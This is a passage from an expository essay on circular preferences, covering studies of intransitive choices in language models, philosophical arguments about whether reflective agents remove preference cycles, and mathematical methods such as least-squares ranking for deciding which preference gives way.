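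Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers handle position bias. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave 17 to 44 percent fewer non-transitive verdicts when they asked about each pair of answers in both orders than when they randomized the order. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave slightly more when asked in both orders. Its preferences in the two orders mostly cancelled out, leaving averages close to 50 percent that a small error could push either way.

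Finally, the studies measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues report loops among random triples, Buchanan and Foster report how often a model that picks A over B and B over C fails to pick A over C, and Chawla and colleagues' main test measures shortfalls that need not involve a loop. A model could therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the last.

### Does a forced choice reveal a preference?

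A forced choice hides gaps in a model's preferences, just as it would for the woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo. Some models don't always keep to the format. When Buchanan and Foster asked Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to choose a portfolio, it gave about a quarter of its probability to replies other than the permitted letters. But allowing a model to decline may not help. When Xu and colleagues let their judge declare a tie, its verdicts became less transitive and more sensitive to position.

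A decisive answer isn't evidence of a strong preference either. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, and GPT-4o chose the same label more than 99 percent of the time. This bias toward one label does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could also decide a choice between two options that the model values almost equally.

Buchanan and Foster asked which portfolio the model preferred, while Jahan and colleagues asked which answer people would prefer. A loop in the second case may come from bad predictions about people, and needn't reflect the judging model's own preferences.

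There is some evidence that forced choices capture more than a habit of picking letters. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option that their forced choices had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. These questions were still hypothetical, and a model might act differently if its choice had consequences.

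Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple linear formula to predict an outcome's value from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the predicted values explained choices almost as well as values fitted to the choices themselves. This suggests that something like a scale of value exists inside these models. But the formula gives each outcome one value regardless of the alternative, so it cannot detect a cycle. To detect one, a researcher would have to check whether an outcome's value changes with what it is compared to.

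Buchanan and Foster's work comes closer to this, because they recorded the scores while the models were choosing. When they added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the gap between the original two portfolios' scores often changed, even though the portfolios themselves stayed the same. With portfolios, these shifts were rarely large enough or in the right direction to produce a loop.

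## Why might a reflective agent remove its circular preferences?

The language models that chose between investment portfolios had to answer immediately, one pair at a time, so they had no chance to notice a loop in their choices. Byrnes thinks an agent that does notice a loop will tend to remove it, because circular preferences work against each other and removing the conflict can serve all of them at once. Economists would call such a change a Pareto improvement, since it makes things better by at least one of the agent's preferences and worse by none.

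### Preferences at cross-purposes

Byrnes made the argument in a reply to Grace's essay *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* It has five steps:

1. An agent has many preferences about how things turn out, and nothing guarantees that they fit together.
2. When two of them work against each other, the agent satisfies each less well than it could.
3. If the agent gets into the habit of noticing such conflicts and preventing them, all its preferences do better.
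4. Learning strengthens habits that serve the agent's preferences, so the agent keeps this habit and acquires others like it.
5. Its circular preferences therefore dwindle.

The argument covers only preferences about future states, so it doesn't apply to someone who enjoys the trading itself.

Byrnes returns to the prize plates to show how an agent might notice a conflict. Suppose the winner has the five lovely plates. She pays 25 cents to switch to the fifteen mixed plates, 25 cents to switch to the five OK ones, and 25 cents to get the lovely ones back. Byrnes expects her to catch on quickly, because she will also compare her position now with her position three steps ago. She has the same plates and 75 cents less. Each trade made her weigh one aspect against another, but these two positions differ only in money.

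Grace illustrates the waste with two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving. They won't cover ground in any direction as well as either would alone. If one wants to go north and the other south, they burn fuel and end up where they began, and both would have done better to stay at home. But different aims don't always lead to waste. If one wants to go north and the other east, taking turns carries them north-east, and both get part of what they want. Byrnes's argument depends on conflicts of the north-south kind.

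The step about learning is the least certain. Each trade around the loop seems like an improvement when the agent makes it, so learning could also strengthen the habit of trading. When the habit of prevention works, the winner just keeps her plates and her money, and she feels better off only if she can picture the loss she avoided. The agent therefore has to be able to remember a full trip around the loop and judge it as one event.

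### The comparison with traders

Byrnes says these habits are loosely analogous to traders looking for arbitrage, a profit from inconsistent prices. If a pound buys 1.25 euros, a euro buys 1.20 dollars, and a dollar buys 0.70 pounds, a trader can turn 100 pounds into 125 euros, then 150 dollars, then 105 pounds. As more traders do this, they push up the price of each currency they buy, until the round trip is no longer profitable.

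None of these traders needs to care whether prices are consistent. Similarly, an agent could become more consistent by pursuing plates and money, without valuing consistency for its own sake.

When the exchange rates among three currencies allow a profitable loop, traders' purchases move the rates until the profit is gone. An agent that notices a loop in its preferences doesn't change them just by noticing, so something else has to cause the change. Traders also remove the profit without finding out which rate was wrong, since a change in any of the three would be enough.

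### Two offers

Suppose a collector rates her plates for beauty and quantity, and starts with 50 units of each. A dealer makes her two offers. Offer 1 takes away 10 units of beauty and adds 5 of quantity. Offer 2 takes away 10 units of quantity and adds 5 of beauty. She thinks mainly of quantity when she hears offer 1 and mainly of beauty when she hears offer 2, so she accepts both.

| What she accepts | Change in beauty | Change in quantity |
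|---|---|---|
| Both offers | −5 | −5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Offer 1 only | −10 | +5 |
| Offer 2 only | +5 | −10 |

She now has 45 units of each. Refusing both offers would have been a Pareto improvement, because it would have left her with more beauty and more quantity. If the dealer repeats the pair of offers ten times, she will have nothing left.

The agent's preferences form a cycle. She starts with 50 units of beauty and 50 of quantity, but would prefer 40 of beauty and 55 of quantity. She prefers 45 of each to that combination, and prefers her original 50 of each to 45 of each.

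No fixed positive weights would lead her to accept both offers. Let *b* be the weight on beauty and *q* the weight on quantity. She accepts offer 1 if 5*q* − 10*b* > 0, and offer 2 if 5*b* − 10*q* > 0. Adding the two conditions gives

−5*b* − 5*q* > 0,

which is impossible when both weights are positive. If neither weight is more than twice the other, she refuses both offers.

With other weights, she accepts one of the offers. For example, if *b* = 1 and *q* = 3, offer 1 is worth 15 − 10 = 5 to her and offer 2 is worth 5 − 30 = −25, so she takes only offer 1 and ends up with 40 units of beauty and 55 of quantity. Her preferences are now consistent, but the result isn't a Pareto improvement over taking both offers, because she has 5 fewer units of beauty, though 10 more of quantity.

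How often each offer comes also matters. Suppose she gets offer 1 three times and offer 2 once. If she accepts everything, she loses 25 units of beauty and gains 5 of quantity, so refusing everything would leave her with less quantity. If she instead refuses offer 2 and one instance of offer 1, she loses 20 units of beauty and gains 10 of quantity, which is 5 better on each than accepting everything. Refusing one of each offer as a pair is always a Pareto improvement here. Refusing all the trades is a Pareto improvement only if neither offer comes more than twice as often as the other. To know which trades to refuse, she needs some idea of what the dealer will offer next.

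The example extends to any number of offers and aspects, as long as the agent judges an offer only by the changes it brings. A theorem that the mathematician Paul Gordan proved in 1873 implies that if no fixed set of positive weights on the aspects would justify every offer the agent accepts, then some combination of those offers, in suitable amounts, leaves the agent no better off on any aspect. So the conflict Byrnes describes always exists in principle, though the agent may never meet the combination that reveals it.

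### How much does the argument establish?

Three claims are easy to confuse: that following circular preferences around the cycle is a bad policy, that some consistent ordering would do better, and that one particular ordering would do better.

Byrnes's argument supports the claim that going round the loop is a bad policy, because the agent could have kept what it had for free. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty describes such an agent as "financially worse off and better off in no respect".

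But an agent can avoid this loss without giving up its cycle. Johanna Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, considers a rule that Nicholas Miller proposed in 1980 for tournaments. An option is "covered" if some rival beats it and also beats everything the option beats. Under this rule, the agent must not knowingly end a series of choices with a covered option.

The pizza customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A mushroom slice that has cost her a cent beats only onion. A free mushroom slice beats both onion and the slice that cost a cent, so it covers the latter. None of the three free slices covers another. Pineapple, for instance, beats mushroom but not onion, which mushroom beats. The rule therefore forbids the slice that cost a cent and allows any of the free ones. To follow it, she must sometimes turn down a slice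 she prefers to the one she has. Like the stamp collector, she has to do that under any rule when all three are on offer.

A consistent ordering would do better only under certain conditions. Like Bales's machine with its successor, the customer can get a consistent ranking only by giving up at least one of her preferences, which frustrates that preference. Suppose she settles on onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third. She will no longer pay to go in a circle, but when a shop has only mushroom and onion, she will take the onion, even though she used to prefer mushroom. If that preference was worth five cents to her and each lap costs one cent, the new ranking leaves her better off only if it saves her more than five laps for each such visit.

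Replacing circular preferences with a ranking is not always a Pareto improvement. Someone with circular preferences among toppings satisfies all of them better if she stops making trades that lead back to where she started. But a ranking gives up one of those preferences, which is then less satisfied when she chooses between only the two toppings it compares. Byrnes's claim that all of an agent's preferences can be better satisfied together fits a habit of blocking wasteful trades better than it fits a permanent change of preference.

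The argument doesn't support any particular ordering. Just as the pizza customer could adopt any of six rankings, the collector could adopt many different weights. She would refuse both of the dealer's original offers whether she weighted beauty and quantity equally or 3 to 2, so those offers don't determine which weights she should adopt. But if he offered her 12 units of quantity for 10 of beauty, she would accept with equal weights (12 − 10 = 2) and refuse with 3-to-2 weights (24 − 30 = −6).

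### Grace's objection

Byrnes was replying to an essay in which Grace doubts that an incoherent agent has any reason to become more coherent. Losing money for nothing is bad for an agent with consistent preferences. But the pizza customer approved of every trade that led to her losing a cent, and by her own preferences the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements in pizza. Grace asks why the customer should make her preferences coherent because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

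Grace then argues that even a little incoherence can make a great many things equally good. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, but in other comparisons is indifferent between an apple and $2. It sells four apples for $1 each and spends the $4 on two apples at $2 each. It was indifferent at every step, so two apples are apparently as good as four. If it had bought back only one, it would have had one apple and $2, which must also be as good as four apples.

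On a graph with apples on one axis and dollars on the other, an indifference curve joins combinations that an agent finds equally good. A consistent agent's curves never cross. This agent has two sets of curves, and by moving along one and then the other it can get from any point to any other. To change its holdings by *x* apples and *y* dollars, it needs to

sell −(2*x* + *y*) apples at $1 and buy −(*x* + *y*) apples at $2,

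where a negative number means trading the other way. If it has credit, it can sell nine apples at $1 and buy five at $2, which turns its four apples into a debt of $1. It can also buy apples at $1 and sell them at $2 until it is rich. It is indifferent to all of this.

The inconsistency between apples and dollars spreads to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this with logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. If the agent's other preferences are consistent but connect to apples and dollars in this way, everything ends up equally good.

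From that position, the agent can say equally well that it would be better to become more coherent or less coherent. Grace doesn't think people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and she has the impression that they become more coherent over time. She wants to know why, and whether the explanation would also apply to an alien machine.

One reader answered that creatures that act on circular preferences tend to die out. This may explain why we see few of them, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to change. Byrnes's reply about machines has a similar gap. He expects designers to build a machine that doesn't conclude that all futures are equally good, because they won't want it to. He may be right, but this leaves open whether the machine would have a reason of its own.

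### Are four apples no better than two?

Grace reaches her conclusion by chaining indifferences together, which assumes that indifference is transitive. An incoherent agent needn't accept that assumption. It may simply prefer four apples when choosing between four and two. Similarly, people with contradictory beliefs don't conclude that every statement is true, because they don't follow every chain of inference to its end.

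Grace can still ask why the direct comparison should overrule the chain, since it can be seen as just another link. The customer's preference for a free mushroom slice over one that costs a cent turns her cycle of three options into a cycle of four. Thoma notes that a permissive rule from Thomas Schwartz (1972) would allow the slice that costs a cent, because the rule allows any option in a loop if nothing outside the loop is better.

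Thoma gives a reason to trust the direct comparison more. When people deliberate about two complicated options, they usually start with what counts for and against each one, such as less pain or more money, and then form a preference by weighing these considerations together. They can make mistakes in the weighing, so a preference between options is a fallible summary of what the agent cares about. An agent has to weigh considerations to compare onion with pineapple, or an apple with a dollar, but not to compare four apples with two, or a free slice with the same slice for a cent. When these judgments conflict, the agent has reason to doubt the ones that required weighing.

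This also answers Grace's point about becoming less coherent. In the collector's table, taking both offers is the only result for which another result is better on one aspect and no worse on the other. An agent with fixed positive weights never ends up with such a result, because the better one has a higher weighted total. So an agent can gain on every aspect by leaving a cycle, but not by leaving a consistent weighting.

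The answer works only for agents whose preferences are based on aspects of the options. Byrnes's brain-like machine is one, since it judges each option by what it notices about it. An agent whose preferences are nothing more than Grace's "decision criteria" has no deeper standard for judging one of them a mistake, so her objection still fully applies to that agent.

Comparing outcomes aspect by aspect also does not rule out every bad path through a cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a "self-torturer" who can turn up a dial in steps, gaining money and a little more pain with each. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, but he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, with a fortune and torturous pain. Byrnes's comparison of "now" with "several steps ago" shows that going from the first setting to the last is a terrible bargain, but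 refusing it would not be a Pareto improvement, because the man would have less money. It would be one only if he would otherwise go on to give back the whole fortune to get rid of the pain.

Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* Thoma is discussing, thinks the self-torturer can use another standard. He can classify settings as good, merely okay or terrible, as well as compare them, and he should not end up in a worse class than he had to. Thoma doubts that these classes are fundamental, because the self-torturer has to weigh pain against money to assign them and can make mistakes there too. Either standard would let him object to where he ended up, even though he approved of every step.

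### Keeping the disorder in one place

Grace suggests another solution, though she says she hasn't thought it through. An agent's incoherence might be limited to some of its preferences. If the customer's preferences were circular only for pizza toppings, she could use her other, coherent preferences to judge her pizza trades.

This works only if the circularity stays among the toppings, which requires the customer to stop paying at some point. If she would always pay a cent for another lap around the cycle, ten thousand laps would take her from a slice and $100 to the same slice and no money. A chain of preferences would then connect very different amounts of money, as Grace feared.

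A reader of Grace's essay compared this with the way people separate sacred values from secular ones. One set can be coherent and the other incoherent if the person refuses to trade between them, or trades in only one direction. Suppose a museum will spend money to acquire paintings but will never sell one. If its managers have circular preferences about office furniture, they may waste money, but they won't lose any paintings. They could still spend the whole budget if they have circular preferences among three paintings and pay a fee for each exchange.

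Byrnes relies on the preference for more money over less, other things being equal, which he expects to stay orderly in almost any agent. He calls this preference a default because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same resources because those resources help with most goals.

A customer whose preferences among pizza toppings are circular still prefers any slice to no slice, and without money she gets none. Each cent she loses therefore threatens something she wants consistently, which gives her preference for money more support than any single preference in the cycle has. This argument is weaker for an agent that has no later use for its money, or whose preferences about what money buys are as inconsistent as its preferences about pizza.

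### Preferences about preferences

An agent could also value getting rid of its circular preferences as an end in itself. In *Preference among preferences* (1974), Richard Jeffrey took up the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have attitudes towards their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, has preferences she would prefer not to have.

*Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to act as if one had it. This definition makes the idea easier to apply to machines, because we can ask which rule of behaviour a machine would choose for itself without asking how it feels about its desires.

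The psychologist Keith Stanovich, quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, describes a struggle to make preferences at different levels agree. In his example, John prefers to smoke but would prefer to prefer not to. John can ask which of these two preferences he would rather have, and he sides with the wish to stop. Stanovich thinks three levels above the original preference is a realistic limit for most people.

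If the pizza customer dislikes having a cycle, she has a reason to remove it regardless of how she values the lost cent. But her wish to be consistent is one more preference, and she could ask why it should override the others. Her preference for mushroom over onion gives her a reason to keep that preference, since a future self without it would choose worse by that standard. Her higher-level preferences could also be circular; for example, she might prefer any consistent ranking to her present cycle but still have circular preferences among those rankings.

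Byrnes thinks people naturally want to reduce contradictions among their other preferences, because doing so is "roughly" a Pareto improvement. The qualifier is needed because a consistent ranking frustrates at least one of the old preferences. Still, an agent that has acquired a general dislike of contradictions may remove one even when doing so isn't a Pareto improvement. For predicting what the agent will do, the strength of this dislike matters more than whether the original argument justified it.

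### Accepting transitivity as a principle

A more direct reason to repair a cycle is that the agent believes rational preferences are transitive. It sees that its own are not and concludes that it should change them.

This is harder than it sounds. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, build a mathematical model of Broome's account of reasoning, as a conscious process that forms new attitudes from existing ones. A reasoning rule consists of a set of premises *P* and a conclusion *c*. If an agent with attitudes *C* holds all the premises, the rule gives it

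*C* ∪ {*c*}.

In other words, the agent keeps all its attitudes and adds the conclusion.

Dietrich and colleagues prove that such reasoning can make an agent satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have that one too", such as transitivity. They also prove that it can't make an agent satisfy any requirement that forbids a combination of attitudes, such as the ban on cycles. An agent with a forbidden combination would have to drop an attitude, and such reasoning only adds them.

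The pizza customer prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, so she infers a preference for onion over mushroom. But she also keeps her existing preference for mushroom over onion. By the same reasoning, she comes to prefer pineapple to onion and mushroom to pineapple. She now holds all three original preferences and their opposites, and if she continues, she will prefer each topping to itself. This satisfies transitivity but makes her preferences even less consistent, much as Grace's agent made everything equally good by following every chain of indifference.

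Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways in which reasoning could still help indirectly:

- It could remove the grounds for a preference, for example by convincing the customer that she ought not to prefer mushroom to onion. The preference might then disappear without further reasoning.
- It could produce a new preference that stops an old one from being renewed, if preferences fade unless something refreshes them.
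- It could produce an explicit preference that crowds out an unconscious one.

In each case, an automatic process removes the old preference after the reasoning is over. This fits Byrnes's account, which gives learned habits a large role. A machine that could edit its own preferences would not need to wait for them to fade, but it would have to decide which one to delete.

*Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers an agent that accepts transitivity and also believes that some options are better than others, regardless of what it prefers. It seems reasonable for the agent to take these beliefs into account when it repairs its preferences. Surprisingly, if the way it does this meets two conditions, an agent with infinitely many options must end up indifferent between all of them except two. The proof doesn't cover an agent with a finite list of options, such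 as the pizza customer.

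## Which preference should give way when a cycle is repaired?

A machine that can edit its own preferences still has to choose which one to change, and the cycle itself doesn't settle that. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can get a consistent ranking by reversing any one of the three:

- If it reverses C over A, the ranking is A, B, C.
- If it reverses A over B, the ranking is B, C, A.
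- If it reverses B over C, the ranking is C, A, B.

Each option comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. The remaining three of the six possible rankings reverse two preferences.

The machine could also become indifferent between all three options, which gives up every preference but reverses none. Or it could drop preferences and put nothing in their place. It would then have to drop two of the three and keep, say, only A over B, because keeping both A over B and B over C would require it to prefer A to C. With no view on how C compares with the others, it might still choose in a circle, like the woman with the job offers in Lisbon and Oslo.

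### Weighing the preferences

Suppose the machine prefers A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1, where the strength might be the price in euros it would pay for the swap. The simplest rule is to reverse the weakest preference, C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, describe a method that uses the amounts as well. They designed it for data such as film ratings from thousands of viewers, but they point out that the "voters" could also be the criteria that one person applies. The method gives each option a score *s*, and chooses the scores so that the differences between them come as close as possible to the strengths. Here that means minimising

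(*s*(A) − *s*(B) − 3)² + (*s*(B) − *s*(C) − 2)² + (*s*(C) − *s*(A) − 1)².

The differences in score around the loop always add up to zero, while the strengths add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The differences must therefore fall short of the strengths by 6 in total, and the sum of the squared shortfalls is smallest when each is 2. Taking 2 away from each strength leaves A ahead of B by 1, B level with C, and A ahead of C by 1. If the scores add up to zero, A scores 2/3 and B and C score −1/3 each.

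This split into a consistent part and a circular part is an example of a Hodge decomposition. The machine now ranks A first, with B and C tied. It has lost its preference for B over C, although that preference was twice as strong as the one the simpler rule would have reversed.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the example, the squared strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the circular part accounts for 2² + 2² + 2² = 12 of that. The scores capture only the remaining seventh, so the machine has little reason to trust them. In any cycle of three, the scores capture less than two thirds of the total. If the strengths are *a*, *b* and *c*, the circular part is (*a* + *b* + *c*)²/3, which is always more than a third of *a*² + *b*² + *c*².

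Squaring the changes is a choice. To remove the cycle, the machine has to reduce the preferences around the loop by a total of 6. If only the total mattered, taking all 6 from one preference would be as good as taking 2 from each of the three. Squaring counts the single change as 36 and the three smaller changes as 12, so it favors spreading the repair. That suits a machine whose comparisons are all slightly wrong, but not one that made a single large mistake.

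### What the strengths must mean

The least-squares method makes sense only if strengths of preference can be added. If A is 3 above B and B is 2 above C, then A should be 5 above C. Prices in euros might behave like this when the amounts are small, but other measures of strength may not.

Jiang and colleagues list four ways to measure strength, and two of them use only how often voters prefer one option to another. One is the difference between the two proportions, and the other is the log odds, the logarithm of their ratio. Suppose a machine that chooses partly at random picks A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 95 percent, and C over A 60 percent.

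| Measure | A over B | B over C | C over A | Least-squares ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in proportions | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| Log odds | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0.41 | B, A, C |

The same choices put A first on one scale and B first on the other, because the step from 80 to 95 percent counts for much more in log odds. Reversing the weakest preference gives A, B, C on both scales, because this method depends only on which number is smallest.

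The right scale for exchange rates is logarithmic because rates multiply. The cycle of trades through three currencies that turned 100 pounds into 105 has a circular part of log 1.05, which the method removes by lowering each rate by about 1.6 percent.

When the machine has compared every pair, an option's score is the total strength of its wins minus the total strength of its defeats, divided by the number of options. Jiang and colleagues identify this with the Borda count, a points system for elections, which gave each of the flat hunter's flats 6 points.

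With many options, the effect of a repair also depends on where the cycles are. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a group of gourmets can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The scores then reliably rank the second group above the first, but not the foods within each group. Similarly, if a language model's cycles occur mainly among similar options, repairing them would change little about its broad priorities.

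### Changing as few preferences as possible

A machine may have a preference between each pair of options but no measure of how strong each preference is. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes choosing the consistent ranking that requires the fewest changes to the original preferences. It represents preferences as arrows between options and counts each arrow added or removed as one change, so reversing an arrow counts as two.

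For the cycle of A, B and C, this rule produces a three-way tie, because each of the three rankings at the start of this section reverses one arrow. If a machine has no preferences among five options, all 120 possible rankings tie. niplav conjectures that the average number of tied rankings grows without limit as the number of options increases, but could not prove it.

Finding even one of the best rankings can be hard. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 77 years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but niplav shows that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Doubling the number of options makes least squares take only about eight times as long. A machine with many preferences might therefore use least squares, or accept a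 ranking that is only roughly the closest.

A repair can also damage preferences that were in good order. niplav imagines an agent with consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general, and suggests that a good repair would leave the two consistent groups as they were. Neither method always does this. Suppose a machine prefers

- D to C,
- C to both A and B, and
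- both A and B to D.

The preference for D over C belongs to two cycles, one through A and one through B. Reversing it breaks both, so the fewest-changes rule reverses it, even if it is by far the strongest. If D over C has strength 10 and the other four preferences have strength 1, least squares keeps it and reverses the other four. If all five have strength 1, least squares reverses only D over C, as the fewest-changes rule does.

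niplav compared the methods on all sets of preferences among up to five options, and on some with six or seven. The fewest-changes rule left consistent parts intact more often on average. It also has a guarantee: if the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in another, the repaired ranking does too. In a shorter summary of the work, niplav (2023) reports judging the methods on seven criteria, two of which are incompatible, so no method could satisfy them all. An earlier post, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, had already concluded that the "right" repair depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences.

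None of these rules takes account of the reasons behind the preferences. The winner of the prize plates might do better to consider those reasons. If she realises that she could take the mixed set and eat off its five lovely plates, she has a reason to stop preferring the OK plates to that set, however strong the preference felt.

An observer who sees only her choices can't tell which of them was the oversight. niplav cites a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that any action fits equally well with a preference for it and with a bias that caused it. To predict how she will repair the cycle, the observer needs to know something about how she made the comparisons.

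### Repairing one cycle at a time

A machine is unlikely to find all its cycles at once. If it repairs each one as it finds it, the preferences it ends up with can depend on which cycle it finds first.

Suppose a gardening machine can plant one of four crops, and has these preferences:

| Preference | Strength |
|---|---|
| Apples over carrots | 1 |
| Carrots over beans | 3 |
| Beans over apples | 2 |
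| Apples over dill | 3 |
| Dill over beans | 3 |
| Carrots over dill | 3 |

Two cycles of three crops share the preference for beans over apples. One runs from apples to carrots to beans and back to apples, and the other from apples to dill to beans and back to apples. Whenever the machine notices a cycle, it reverses the weakest preference in it.

If the machine notices the carrot cycle first, it reverses its preference for apples over carrots. This leaves the dill cycle in place, and when the machine notices that cycle, it reverses its preference for beans over apples. Its final ranking is carrots, apples, dill, beans.

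If the agent notices the dill cycle first, it reverses its preference for beans over apples, which also breaks the carrot cycle. No cycles remain, and the final ranking is apples, carrots, dill, beans.

So the machine plants carrots in one case and apples in the other, although it started with the same preferences and followed the same rule. Least squares, which uses all six preferences together, also ranks carrots first, so the first result isn't clearly a mistake, even though the machine reversed two preferences when reversing one would have been enough. Carrots score 1.25 and apples 0.5, because the machine strongly prefers carrots to both beans and dill and only slightly prefers apples to carrots.

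The machine may never revisit the result, because once its ranking is consistent, no conflict remains to prompt another change. It can go back and repair its old preferences all together only if it kept a record of them.

To predict what a reflective machine will want, then, one has to know its present preferences, its rule for repairing them, and which conflicts it will meet first. The order may depend on its training or on who happens to offer it what. Grace similarly thinks that where an agent ends up depends on what its preferences are like, how it detects problems and how it resolves them, and she doubts that there is always a "right" correction.

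But she also expects most repairs to leave an agent close to where it started. If it was indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to end up wanting something unrelated. The gardening machine fits this, since dill and beans come third and fourth whichever cycle it repairs first. A forecaster could be confident that it won't plant beans and still not know what it will plant. That uncertainty could matter a great deal if the top options differ greatly in their effects on other people.

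### Can reasoning pick the preference to drop?

So far the machine has followed a mechanical rule. A person would be more likely to try to reason her way out of the cycle, but in Broome's account reasoning has trouble with this task. As Dietrich and colleagues present it, Broome thinks reasoning works on what an agent's attitudes are about, not on the attitudes themselves. The pizza customer can think about onion and mushroom without thinking about her preference for one over the other, just as a child can draw a conclusion from two beliefs without having the concept of a belief. The question "Which of my preferences should I drop?" is about her attitudes, so it requires a more sophisticated kind of reasoning.

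Even if she answers it, her reasoning can only add attitudes, so Broome relies on automatic processes to remove the old preference.

Suppose that the preference she reasons her way to crowds out the one it contradicts, which is one of the processes that Dietrich and colleagues suggest. The result depends on which two preferences she starts from:

| Preferences she starts from | Her conclusion | Preference it displaces | Final ranking |
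|---|---|---|---|
| Onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom | Onion over mushroom | Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |
| Pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over onion | Pineapple over onion | Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Mushroom over onion, onion over pineapple | Mushroom over pineapple | Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |

Each line of reasoning is as good as the others. The preference that gives way is the one she wasn't thinking about, which needn't be the weakest or the least well founded. This is another example of order-dependence, here in an agent with only one cycle.

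She might avoid the arbitrary choice by dropping two of her preferences and leaving gaps, but gaps are also hard to fill by reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* but has no view on *x* and *y*. If it adopts the rule "always come to prefer *x* to *y*", it closes the gap but creates a cycle. They prove more generally that if every attitude that could fill a gap conflicts with some otherwise acceptable set of attitudes, no fixed set of reasoning rules can always fill the gap without sometimes making a consistent agent inconsistent. They suggest that automatic processes then settle the choice, influenced by context. A repair that leaves gaps could therefore bring back the dependence on framing that helped to cause the cycle.

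An agent that becomes indifferent may be unable to choose, like Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Broome answers that the ass may have one rule that leads it to the left bale and another that leads it to the right, and is free to choose which to follow. Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing in this account stops the ass from following both rules and forming two conflicting intentions. A machine's designers can easily solve the problem in practice by having it break ties at random. Random tie-breaking is a mechanism outside reasoning, of the kind Broome relies on elsewhere.

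### Beliefs about what is really better

An agent could also ask which option is actually better and change its preferences accordingly. Nissan-Rozen's theorem, mentioned earlier, from *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?*, limits how far this can help. It shows that an agent with infinitely many options ends up indifferent between all but two of them if its repairs respond to its beliefs about what is better in a way that meets two conditions, which Nissan-Rozen regards as natural.

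An agent that tried to repair a few preferences would thus lose nearly all of them. Few people would consider this a good repair, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to doubt that its conditions should all be imposed together than as a prediction of what agents will do.

The theorem applies only when there are infinitely many options. Such sets are easy to construct. For example, a lottery that gives onion with some probability, and otherwise mushroom, is a different option for every probability between 0 and 1. But a machine that records probabilities to three decimal places can distinguish only 1,001 of these lotteries, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nor does the theorem imply that such a machine would be indifferent between almost all of the 1,001, because a result about infinitely many options can fail completely for every finite number, however large.

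*Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* also uses a formal result to examine how people reason about which of two acts is better. It concludes that only one version of moral cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs, can plausibly explain this reasoning. In that version, moral beliefs come in degrees, so someone can be 95 percent sure that one act is better than another but only 60 percent sure about a comparison with a third.

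Degrees of belief give an agent something to weigh, but they don't remove a cycle by themselves. Suppose the pizza customer thinks that one of three rankings is correct and gives each a probability of one third:

- onion, pineapple, mushroom
- pineapple, mushroom, onion
- mushroom, onion, pineapple

She is two-thirds sure that onion is better than pineapple, two-thirds sure that pineapple is better than mushroom, and two-thirds sure that mushroom is better than onion. These beliefs are consistent, but if she prefers whichever topping of each pair is more likely to be better, her preferences form the original cycle again.

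To get out of the cycle, she has to consider how much better one topping might be than another. Suppose that if the first ranking is correct, onion is worth 10, pineapple 1 and mushroom 0, while under each of the other rankings the toppings are worth 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. On average, onion is worth 11/3 and the other two are worth 1 each. She would then rank onion first and the others equal, but this requires a common scale of value, as the least-squares method did.

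## Does reflection reduce cycles in practice?

When researchers show people their own circular choices and invite them to reconsider, most people revise them to remove the cycle. Byrnes would expect this of an agent that notices a cycle. But practice, a wish to please the experimenter, or more careful answers could produce the same result, and the experiments only partly rule these out. There is much less evidence for language models.

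### Showing people their loops

The most direct test is in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020). They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement and to choose between every pair of five plans, some riskier than others. The students made these choices in three formats, which showed the plans as paths through a decision tree, as gambles in several stages, and as gambles with a single draw.

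If a student's choices in one format formed a loop, the researchers later told the student on screen that they couldn't work out how to rank those plans, and asked whether the student would like to rank them. The student could tick a box to refuse. If the student gave a ranking, the program changed the earlier choices to match it.

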